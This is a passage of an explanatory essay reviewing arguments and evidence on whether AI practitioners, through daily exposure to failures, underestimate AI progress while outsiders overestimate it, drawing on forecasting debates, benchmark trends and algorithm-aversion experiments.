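# Whether working closely with AI failures makes practitioners underestimate AI progress

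## The two claims and what would count as evidence

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress differ widely, and people disagree about whose to trust. Practitioners, who build, train, test or regularly work with AI systems, see those systems go wrong every day. Outsiders, who know AI mainly through news, demonstrations or casual use, see much less of this. Some writers argue that daily contact with failure leads practitioners to expect too little progress in the coming years, while others argue that outsiders expect too much because they lack it.

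The two claims can both be true, since practitioners may underestimate AI progress while outsiders overestimate it. Both groups may also underestimate it, or both may overestimate it. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

### What each side holds

The practitioner claim is that people at the frontier underestimate AI progress because they spend their days on whatever does not work yet. Once a part works, they move on to the next problem, so the job keeps feeling hard however fast the systems improve. Anyone who judges the remaining distance by that feeling will keep overestimating it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this charge in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) against heads of AI laboratories who wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual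 work, was decades away. In their popular articles, he complained, "they just talk about the painstaking difficulty of this year's tools."

The best-known version of the outsider claim comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He holds that people who watch an AI system perform one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks. "Usually that estimate is wildly overinflated," he writes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. Judging people this way works well enough, since someone who can do one task can usually do related ones, but Brooks thinks it fails with machines. He also thinks companies make the problem worse by hiding the people who help the machine, so that outsiders credit it with work those people did. His examples include driverless cars in San Francisco whose remote staff stepped in every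 couple of minutes, and shops without checkouts where workers in India watched video of each customer to see what went into the basket.

Similar warnings predate today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) cautioned that advances could "dazzle" the public, policymakers and investors. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained of "demoware", software that looks good in a demonstration but falls short in the real world.

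But if skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at the next, the warning applies to failures as much as to successes. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes systems that surpass people on advanced mathematics problems but sometimes fail at elementary-school ones. Just as an outsider who sees only the advanced problem will overrate such a system, a practitioner working on the elementary one may underrate it.

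### Why naming a bias settles little

Critics have also accused each group of the opposite error. In *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, Goldman (2025) reported a common complaint among industry insiders that outsiders wrongly believe progress has stalled. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly made a similar argument in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble to the early days of COVID-19, when commentators missed an exponential trend that was already clear in the data.

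Some people argue that practitioners expect too much. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* gives a general reason, which is that people asked directly when their own project will be done tend to name a date far too early. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* adds a historical explanation. It describes how researchers on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, worked through decades of scepticism and proved the sceptics wrong, and says many now dismiss further doubts as coming from uninformed outsiders.

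All four accusations rest on believable psychology. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that one can think of a bias for and a bias against almost any opinion. For example, supporters of a moon colony may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike technology. The person closest to a question often has the most reason to lean one way but also knows the most about it. One can discount that person's view as biased or defer to it as informed, and Alexander suspects that most people choose whichever suits their side. Another blogger, Kuhn, objects that accusing people of bias does not address the substance of their position.

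A biased judgment can still be correct. *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias* (Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner, 2024) uses simulations and empirical work to show that bias regularly accompanies even judgments that are accurate on average. The paper is about how people judge other people, but the same logic applies to forecasts of AI progress. Seeing failures every day might make a practitioner expect slower progress, while pride in the work makes them expect faster progress, and the two biases might cancel out and leave the forecast accurate.

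Alexander accepts arguments from bias when they bring surprising new information, when someone has measured the bias, or when a less biased source is available. For AI forecasts, the obvious way to measure bias is to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Direction, comparison and cause

Each claim combines three statements that need separate tests. The first is that practitioners forecast less progress than occurs or, in the other claim, that outsiders forecast more. The second is that the group makes this error more than other groups do. The third is that the group makes it because of how much or how little failure its members see.

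Practitioners can underestimate AI progress without underestimating it more than outsiders do. Suppose both groups forecast next year's best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. If practitioners predict 50 percent, outsiders predict 40, and the actual score is 70, both forecasts are too low, but the practitioners' is closer. If outsiders had predicted 65 instead, practitioners would have underestimated progress more, but this wouldn't show that working closely with AI failures was the cause. Practitioners also differ from outsiders in age, training and income, in what they risk by making a bold public forecast, and in how they interpret the question. Any of these differences might explain the 15-point gap.

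Seeing failures could also lower practitioners' forecasts without making them underestimate progress. If they started out far too optimistic, they could still expect too much after seeing the failures, but their forecasts would be more accurate than before.

Most of the available evidence doesn't test whether working with AI failures causes people to underestimate progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, for instance, checked experts' predictions of AI milestones and counted six that were too early and six that were too late. This suggests that experts don't consistently err in one direction, but it can't show whether outsiders would have done better. A survey that asks both groups about the 2030s can reveal a disagreement without revealing who is wrong. A forecasting tournament with both groups and known results can show which way each group errs and which is more accurate. To test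 the cause, a researcher has to vary how much failure people see, ideally at random, or follow the same people as their exposure changes. Even then, an hour in a laboratory can show how one mistake changes someone's opinion of a tool, but not what ten years of mistakes do to a forecast for 2035.

### Three ways of being close to AI

Being "close to the technology" can mean at least three things: often seeing AI systems fail in one's own work, knowing how engineers build and train the systems, or having access to unreleased results inside a leading company. The practitioner claim concerns only the first, exposure to failures. Yudkowsky's essay touches on all three. The laboratory heads he criticised cited their daily dealings with unintelligent systems and their not knowing how to build AGI with present methods. He also argued that someone outside the leading project cannot tell from personal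 knowledge how near it is to success.

Exposure to AI failures, knowledge of training methods and early access to new models are often found in different people. A lawyer who corrects AI-drafted contracts all day sees many failures but may know nothing about training methods. A professor of machine learning may understand the methods thoroughly but see new models only when everyone else does. An executive at an AI company sees next year's model early but may rarely have to fix its mistakes.

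Exposure to failures, early access to new models and knowledge of the methods may pull forecasts in different directions. Seeing a much better model early should raise a person's expectations, even if recent failures lowered them. Knowledge of the methods could raise or lower expectations, since an expert may recognise that one flaw is easy to fix and that another has resisted every attempt. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders have the most visibility into coming systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It adds that they are selected for optimism and have funds to raise. Their high forecasts therefore do not refute the practitioner claim. Low forecasts from university researchers do not confirm it either, because those researchers may lack access. A fair test would compare people with similar knowledge and similar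 access who see different amounts of failure.

### Level and trend

The level is how well systems perform now, and the trend is how fast that performance is changing. The failures practitioners see at work are direct evidence about the level, but it is less obvious what they show about the trend.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

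H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Here H₀ is the level and d describes the trend. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls the level the intercept and the trend the slope. He reports that GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of that year, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 26 minutes at 80 percent. The doubling time was about the same at both rates, and METR's overall estimate was roughly seven months.

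Barak is sure that models do worse in real work than on benchmarks, because real tasks are vaguer and success is harder to judge. He calls this a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may multiply the horizon by a constant c, smaller than 1. A constant tax would delay any given horizon by d × log₂(1/c) months, where d is the doubling time in months. If the doubling time is seven months, a tax that leaves a tenth of the benchmark horizon adds a delay of about 23 months. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds about 17 months. A practitioner could therefore be right that a system's horizon is a tenth as long in real work as on benchmarks, but badly wrong to conclude that useful systems are decades away.

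This holds only if the tax stays constant. If it grows as tasks get longer, progress on real work is slower than the benchmarks suggest, and the people who see the failures might be the first to notice. Barak treats the question as open, though he is not convinced that messiness affects the slope.

The trend is also in dispute. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and places the fastest growth in the past. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), describes a University of Pennsylvania preprint that argued a plateau was coming; on the day it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Every exponential eventually flattens, but as Alexander points out in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), we can't tell from this when it will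 happen.

Writers easily slip from describing what AI can do now to predicting how fast it will improve. Marcus reported in 2022 that an image generator drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. This was sound evidence about the systems of that time, but his conclusion that human-level AI was probably still decades away needed a further argument about the rate of change.

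### Capability, adoption and danger

Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, while adoption is how far people use it and how far it changes the economy. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), blames many bad predictions on people who confuse the two. Even software, he writes, typically takes 20 years or more to spread. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Reshaping an economy has taken more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

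Barak's figures show how far the two could diverge. He makes the deliberately aggressive assumption that the share of an industry's tasks AI can't do halves every six months. AI would then go from being able to do half of the tasks to 97 percent of them in two years. He notes that this ignores adoption, and that automation has advanced slowly and steadily over the past 80 years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes that slow adoption is separate from capability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope" and says that firms make little use of the models outside coding because the models lack the necessary abilities. He notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. Adoption figures are evidence of capability if Patel is right, but only weak evidence if Brooks is. Either way, a forecast needs to be scored against the outcome it predicted,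 whether that was jobs or test results.

A forecast of progress is also different from a judgment of danger. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people who knew aliens would land in thirty years would start preparing today. Someone can expect AGI late and worry a great deal, or expect it soon and feel calm because they think engineers will keep it under control. So we can't conclude that a practitioner expects slow progress just because they call fears about AI overblown.

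### What to expect if each claim is true

| Kind of evidence | If the practitioner claim is true | If the outsider claim is true | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that show people AI failures or successes | Seeing failures makes people expect less of later systems than those systems achieve | Seeing a polished success makes people expect too much on other tasks | Cause, mostly for judgments of the present level |
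| Surveys of several groups | People who see more failures expect slower progress than others with the same knowledge and access | Outsiders expect faster progress than practitioners | Differences between groups, but not who is wrong |
| Forecasts scored against results | Practitioners guess too low, and by more than other groups | Outsiders guess too high, and by more than other groups | Direction and comparison |
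| Studies of developers at work | Developers think AI tools help them less than they do | People who do not do the work think the tools help more than they do | Direction, for the level only |
| Past technologies | Builders expected the breakthrough later than it came, more often than observers did | Observers expected it earlier than it came, more often than builders did | Direction and sometimes comparison, if the cases are not hand-picked |
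| Researchers who changed their minds | They report that daily failures had held their forecasts down | Outsiders lower their forecasts once they work with the systems | Hints about cause, from people's own accounts |

Surveys are the easiest of these to misread. If outsiders expect faster progress than practitioners do, the gap fits both claims, since practitioners could be too pessimistic or outsiders too optimistic. If practitioners expect faster progress, the gap counts against the simplest version of both claims, though practitioners' access to unreleased results could be masking the effect of seeing failures every day.

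## What daily failures can and cannot tell about the future

Practitioners who see AI systems fail every day may be right to expect slower progress, because a failure can be good evidence that a system lacks some ability. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues in detail that this way of learning from experience goes wrong.

### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Yudkowsky criticised popular articles that put AGI decades away, and found three reasons in them for this view. The writers did not know how to build AGI with existing methods. They worked long hours to get any results, and thought the public did not realise how hard this was. They also spent a lot of time with AI systems and saw how often these lacked common sense.

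His case against them has four steps:

1. Researchers judge how far away AGI is by their own ignorance of how to build it, the difficulty of their work and the stupidity of their systems.
2. They would have the same three impressions whether AGI was five years away or fifty.
3. The impressions are therefore weak evidence about the date.
4. Researchers treat them as strong evidence anyway, and conclude that AGI is far away.

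Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how weak the evidence would be:

odds of "soon" afterwards = odds of "soon" before × P(work feels hard if soon) / P(work feels hard if late).

Suppose a researcher gives AGI within five years a 20 percent chance, and that the work would feel hard with 95 percent probability if AGI were that near and 99 percent if it were not. Finding the work hard should then lower the researcher's estimate only to about 19 percent, so dropping to 2 percent would be an overreaction. The argument also gives no reason to think that AGI is near. Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether it is, and wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of such breakthroughs with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

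The argument is stronger for some impressions than for others. On the impression that nobody knows how to build AGI, Yudkowsky holds that inventors often cannot see how to do something until shortly before they do it. He cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who badly misjudged their own breakthroughs a few years beforehand. But stories like these don't prove a bias. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before rolling the 1. The last forecast misses by 19, yet it was the right forecast. If breakthroughs arrive this way, experts can reasonably keep saying "decades" until the breakthrough happens.

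Yudkowsky is more persuasive when he argues that work at the frontier is always hard, because companies pay engineers to do what nobody can do easily yet. He asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, which he thought was about right, although he didn't know the respondents' credentials. This is a good reason to expect difficult things to become easy. But in 2017 nobody could build AGI even with great effort, and the argument gives no reason to expect that impossible things will become possible.

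Yudkowsky expected AI systems to keep seeming stupid to researchers until AGI arrived. He argued that researchers are impressed by abilities that still seem magical to them, and stop being impressed once they know how to engineer them. This now looks too strong. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a vague request and getting back a working application ten minutes later. He called it a "baby general intelligence", but still didn't expect AI that learns on the job like a person until about 2032. Patel is a podcaster, not a researcher, but his reaction shows that a regular user can see systems getting cleverer well before he thinks AGI has arrived.

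Yudkowsky offers only thin evidence that researchers really do rely on these impressions. He had read their popular articles and found no sign that they had considered how much better future tools would be. He also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. For example, a system must work out what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best score was then between 50 and 60 percent.

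A few months later a new method reached about 70 percent. The researcher's two-year prediction probably still held, since BERT, a leading Google model from late 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one version of the test. But DeBERTa, a model from 2020, scored 96 percent on that version, so anyone who had taken the low scores as a sign that the problem would last for decades was soon proved wrong.

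Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress. That doesn't quite follow, because long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones. Someone can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing next Tuesday's weather. But this requires knowing a cause, such as the tilt of the Earth, and a researcher who is sure that AGI is decades away needs comparable knowledge.

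### Constantin's reply

Sarah Constantin, then working on applications of AI, replied under the essay that she had such reasons. She thought AI would need to form concepts and models of the world, and that the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. Systems were also very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. Where benchmark scores had improved, they had usually done so in line with processing power, which made her doubt that researchers had found much better algorithms. She was confident that nobody would build strong AI within five to ten years using only concepts published by 2017, but she admitted that her answers contradicted each other when people pressed her for dates.

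These claims are about what the systems lacked, not how hard her job felt, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't answer them. They have had mixed success since. Language models did learn to pick up new tasks from a few examples. The dependence on processing power turned out to be a reason for optimism, because companies could buy more of it. Patel attributes the past decade's progress to growth of more than fourfold a year in the computing power used for training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out earlier in 2017, so it was among the concepts Constantin allowed. Her ten-year period runs until late 2027, and AGI may still need ideas that nobody had published when she wrote.

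She also said that when new papers from the top conferences surprised her, about half the time it was because she hadn't known AI could do something, and half the time because it still couldn't do something she thought it could. Programs that divide a picture into objects, for instance, did much worse than she expected when one object partly hid another. She used this to argue that no secret laboratory was far ahead of the published work, but it also bears on bias. If contact with failures had pushed her expectations too low, AI should have done better than she expected in most of these cases. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns what AI could do at the time, not how it would progress, but any practitioner could keep a similar tally.

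### Failure reports that outlast the systems

Researchers also learn about failures by reading about them, and they keep reading papers long after the systems described are obsolete. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives examples from research on language technology. Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean writing that makes the best current systems look much less capable than they are.

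Bowman's main example is a 2017 paper by Jia and Liang, who used a simple program to alter the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The changes fooled the software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test, but 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77 on those versions, making about half as many errors. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and he found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

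Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all about pretrained language models, the dominant type since 2018. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. In a second sample, from a conference later that year, the median was two years. Some delay is unavoidable because careful analysis takes time, but researchers could have run many of the same analyses on newer models with little extra work.

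Other reports were current but misapplied. Some researchers build a test by collecting questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero on the test however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman notes that one could even build such a test against a careful human from questions on which that person disagrees with the majority. Authors nevertheless cite low scores on these tests as if they were ordinary exam results, and one paper used them to conclude that language models ignore negation. Bowman found that later papers also misapplied a philosophical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, citing it as though they had found a defect in particular models. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and the outside world. Bowman accepts this on their definition,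 but points out that it cannot be used to predict how well a system will translate or answer questions.

The errors spread through citation when an author repeats that "models" fail at something without saying which model failed and when. Readers then see the successes of the newest systems alongside the weaknesses of much older ones, and start to doubt the successes. Reports of failures also go out of date, because developers make sure that each new model can do what the last one could but have no reason to reproduce its failures. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

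A delay of two or three years matters a great deal when systems improve quickly. METR estimated that the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months. At that rate, a system from three years ago would have a horizon about one thirty-fifth as long as today's. This only illustrates how large the effect of a delay could be, because METR's trend comes from a later period and mostly from software tasks.

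Bowman's examples show that some researchers underestimated how capable AI was. But he chose them to make a point, and he doesn't estimate how common the mistake was or say whether outsiders did better. He thinks hype is real, and probably worst in company publicity and the media. He also finds some of the pessimism understandable, because impressive benchmark scores had so often led to disappointment.

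Bowman's examples also don't show that working closely with failures caused people to underestimate AI progress. He blames careless citation and a wish to counter hype. The papers he criticises repeated other people's findings about old models. Someone who worked with the newest model every day would also have seen it fail, but would have noticed that it no longer failed in the old ways.

### What a failure can reveal

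Brooks gives the best reasons for taking failures seriously. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) warned against confusing performance on a task with general competence. Brooks (2017) explained the difference with a photograph. If a person tells us that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far one can throw it and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions at all. Someone who saw only the captions would have credited the systems with knowledge they did not have, a mistake that a single follow-up question would have exposed.

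Today's language models can answer all of Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. The failure accurately showed the limits of the systems of 2017, but it would have been a poor guide to those of 2026. Brooks thought that AI had probably been overestimated in the short run and underestimated in the long run, although he expected the long run to be very long. In January 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted him as saying that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace the world's drivers and scientists.

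Driverless cars fit his view better. In 1987 a van built by a team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with a computer steering nearly all the way, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. By 2017, when Brooks wrote, no company had put driverless cars into general use. The vehicles in those early drives could not yet cope with everything else a driver meets, and people who worked on them knew this better than people who read about them.

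Yudkowsky accepts part of this reasoning. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people had thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess didn't require it. An outsider who counts AI's victories therefore sees a sample biased towards tasks with shortcuts.

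### One task, seen from both sides

Companies also choose which attempts to show. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an AI system gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the whole attempt and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose that the company records ten attempts and publishes the best. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

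1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

A practitioner who runs the system sees it fail about two times in three, while an outsider who watches the video almost certainly sees it succeed. Both have accurately observed the same system.

The next two rows of the table show what happens when developers halve the error rate per step, and then halve it again.

| Success per step | One attempt at 20 steps | Best of ten attempts | Longest task with even odds of success |
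|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 99% | about 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 60% | 99.99% | about 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 78% | nearly 100% | about 55 steps |

The last column is a simple version of METR's time horizon, and it doubles each time the error rate halves. The practitioner can easily see this progress as long as the task stays the same, but the outsider can't, because the video looked perfect from the start. A written record of failures over several generations of models would be good evidence about the trend, much better than any number of videos.

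But practitioners rarely keep working on the same task. If they take on tasks of 40 steps after the first improvement and 80 after the second, their success rate stays nearly constant, at 36, 36 and then 37 percent. The system can now handle tasks four times as long, but they still see it fail about two times in three. This example illustrates Yudkowsky's point about frontier work. Practitioners would be wrong to treat a steady failure rate as a sign of slow progress without noticing how much harder the tasks have become.

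These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures are often related. If a system always succeeds on 36 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest because each includes a step it cannot do, one attempt at a random task still succeeds 36 percent of the time. Trying the same task ten times would not improve those odds, and neither would making the other steps more reliable. By contrast, a system that detects and repairs its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Practitioners can tell these cases apart by running the same task several times, which someone watching a published video cannot do.

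For some tasks, a system's best attempt is close to what it can deliver in practice. Brooks notes that search engines show several results and rely on the user to choose among them, so the right answer only has to be near the top. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, nine failed attempts matter little once the tenth succeeds. But a robot that breaks the dishes on nine evenings out of ten is useless, so a video of the tenth evening would be misleading.

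### Patel and the missing ability

Patel's 2025 essay gives a clear example of firsthand experience with AI failures changing a forecast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast. He asked the models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. The experience made him expect AGI later than before.

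Patel thought the results were mediocre because the models did not learn from experience. A human editor gets better over six months by noticing what the audience likes and what the boss always changes. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. In terms of the worked example, he was describing a missing ability rather than a high error rate. He gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

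Patel's critics answered with their own experience. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called the failures a "Skill Issue" and thought a hundred hours was too little to learn what the tools could do. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, wrote that once he works out how to make AI do something, the job is done for good. Patel had observed that some people were too pessimistic because they hadn't tried the best models on work they knew well. Regular use exposes people to successes as well as failures, and can raise their forecasts of AI progress as easily as lower them.

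In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but more useful only at the rate pessimists had predicted. He admitted that if someone had shown him the best models of 2025 in 2020, he would have been certain they could automate half of all knowledge work. Because they could not, he concluded that he had underestimated what the work involves. He had revised his idea of the goal after seeing models fall short, and he expected to do so again. He thought human-level learning on the job was another five to ten years away. He also found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI.

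In November 2026 Patel changed his mind about how soon AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier that year he would have said this was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because a computer can check whether a new training method works. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year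 earlier, mostly because of AI.

Patel's experience with his own work had not changed. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agreed about the failures. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He now believes that AI can speed up AI research without being able to edit videos, and that faster research will then supply the missing abilities. Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty is in finding good measures for AI to improve on. Patel answered that AI research already has some, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

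Patel's reversal fits the practitioner claim in one respect, because AI failures in his own work had lengthened his forecast and evidence from outside that work shortened it again. It doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, since his dates of 2028 and 2032 are still in the future and AI still lacks the ability he found missing in 2025. Wiblin (2026) reviewed the year's evidence and listed the gap between clean test tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI manage a real café and a shop, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Daily failures in ordinary jobs are also evidence about this gap, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon do AI research, the question that led Patel to change his forecast.

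### Distance and certainty

Sociologists of science studied how closeness affects confidence long before the current debate about AI. Harry Collins, who followed physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, summed up one finding in his 1985 book *Changing Order* as "distance lends enchantment". Scientists who run an experiment know about the repairs, doubtful readings and judgment calls, while people further away see only the published result and are more certain of it.

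Applied to AI, Collins's idea predicts that people far from the work will hold firmer views in both directions, depending on which reports reach them. If they hear about successes, confidence in what the systems can do should rise steadily with distance. Engineers would be the most doubtful, their managers less so and the general public least of all. This is close to the outsider claim. Failures can also look more certain from a distance. The 2017 reading-test paper was about particular models, but by 2020 an author who cited it was writing about deep learning in general.

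Donald MacKenzie proposed a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The engineers knew the systems' weaknesses and were fairly uncertain about the missiles' accuracy. The most confident people were those who were committed to the missile programme but did not produce the knowledge behind it. People who distrusted the programme, or backed a rival technology such as the bomber, were very uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work dips at the confident group in the middle.

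For AI, the trough would contain people such as sales staff, investors and managers whose plans depend on the technology but who don't test it themselves. Engineers would doubt the systems because they see the failures, and outsiders who dislike AI companies would doubt them because they distrust what the companies say. MacKenzie's pattern differs from Collins's mainly in predicting that these outsiders will be doubtful despite their distance.

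Both ideas concern people's certainty about the level of a technology, not its trend, and neither shows who is right. But they suggest that a survey should not treat outsiders as one group. If it combines investors who have bet on AI with people who refuse to use it, their average answer may be close to the engineers', which would hide even a large effect of distance.

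## Experiments on how people judge AI after seeing it fail or succeed

Controlled experiments can test whether seeing AI fail makes people underestimate it, because the researchers decide who sees a failure. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments, mostly with lay people and mostly about how well a system works now. Seeing errors lowers people's confidence in a machine, sometimes unreasonably, but people also read too much into successes.

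### Losing confidence in an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported the best-known experiments. The title is their name for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. The task was to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions with smaller errors. Participants were randomly split into four groups. One saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

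People who had seen the model's results bet on it less often than people who had not, and were less confident in it, rating their confidence at about 2.6 versus 3.1 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

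The effect also appeared when 410 people online ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task where people's error was nearly twice the model's. Because some earlier studies had shown weaker results, the researchers repeated this one with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

These participants chose badly, but seeing the errors had made some of their beliefs more accurate. In the admissions study, people who had seen no results thought that 47 percent of the model's predictions would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while those who had watched only the model said 28 percent. Each such prediction earned a dollar, and the model earned $1.78 on average over ten predictions, so the true figure was about 18 percent. In the larger airline study, people without experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, people who had watched it expected 15,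 and the actual number works out to 6. But people who saw both sets of results overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.4.

Seeing the model fail lowered people's expectations, but most of those who had watched it still expected too many direct hits.

Their choices also didn't follow directly from their beliefs. In the admissions study, people who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to be close 37 percent of the time and themselves 32 percent. Yet most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) similarly found that people underused AI predictions, and that overconfidence in their own judgment was a major reason. A practitioner who refuses to use an AI tool may therefore still think well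 of it.

In an exploratory question in the 2015 studies, participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about this model, which was a fixed formula. But anyone who thinks of AI in the same way will underestimate its progress, because developers keep replacing each system with a better one. There is some evidence that this belief affects how much trust people lose in an algorithm after an error. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues in which an error reduced trust in an algorithm no more than it reduced trust in a person, provided that the algorithm could learn.

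Control over an algorithm may also affect how people judge it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Engineers can usually change the systems they work on much more than that, so they may react to errors less strongly than participants in the 2015 experiments did.

### Blaming one system for another's failure

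Bowman found researchers citing the failures of old language models as if they applied to new ones. Longoni and colleagues tested a related habit, judging one algorithm by another's failure, in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, 205 participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36).

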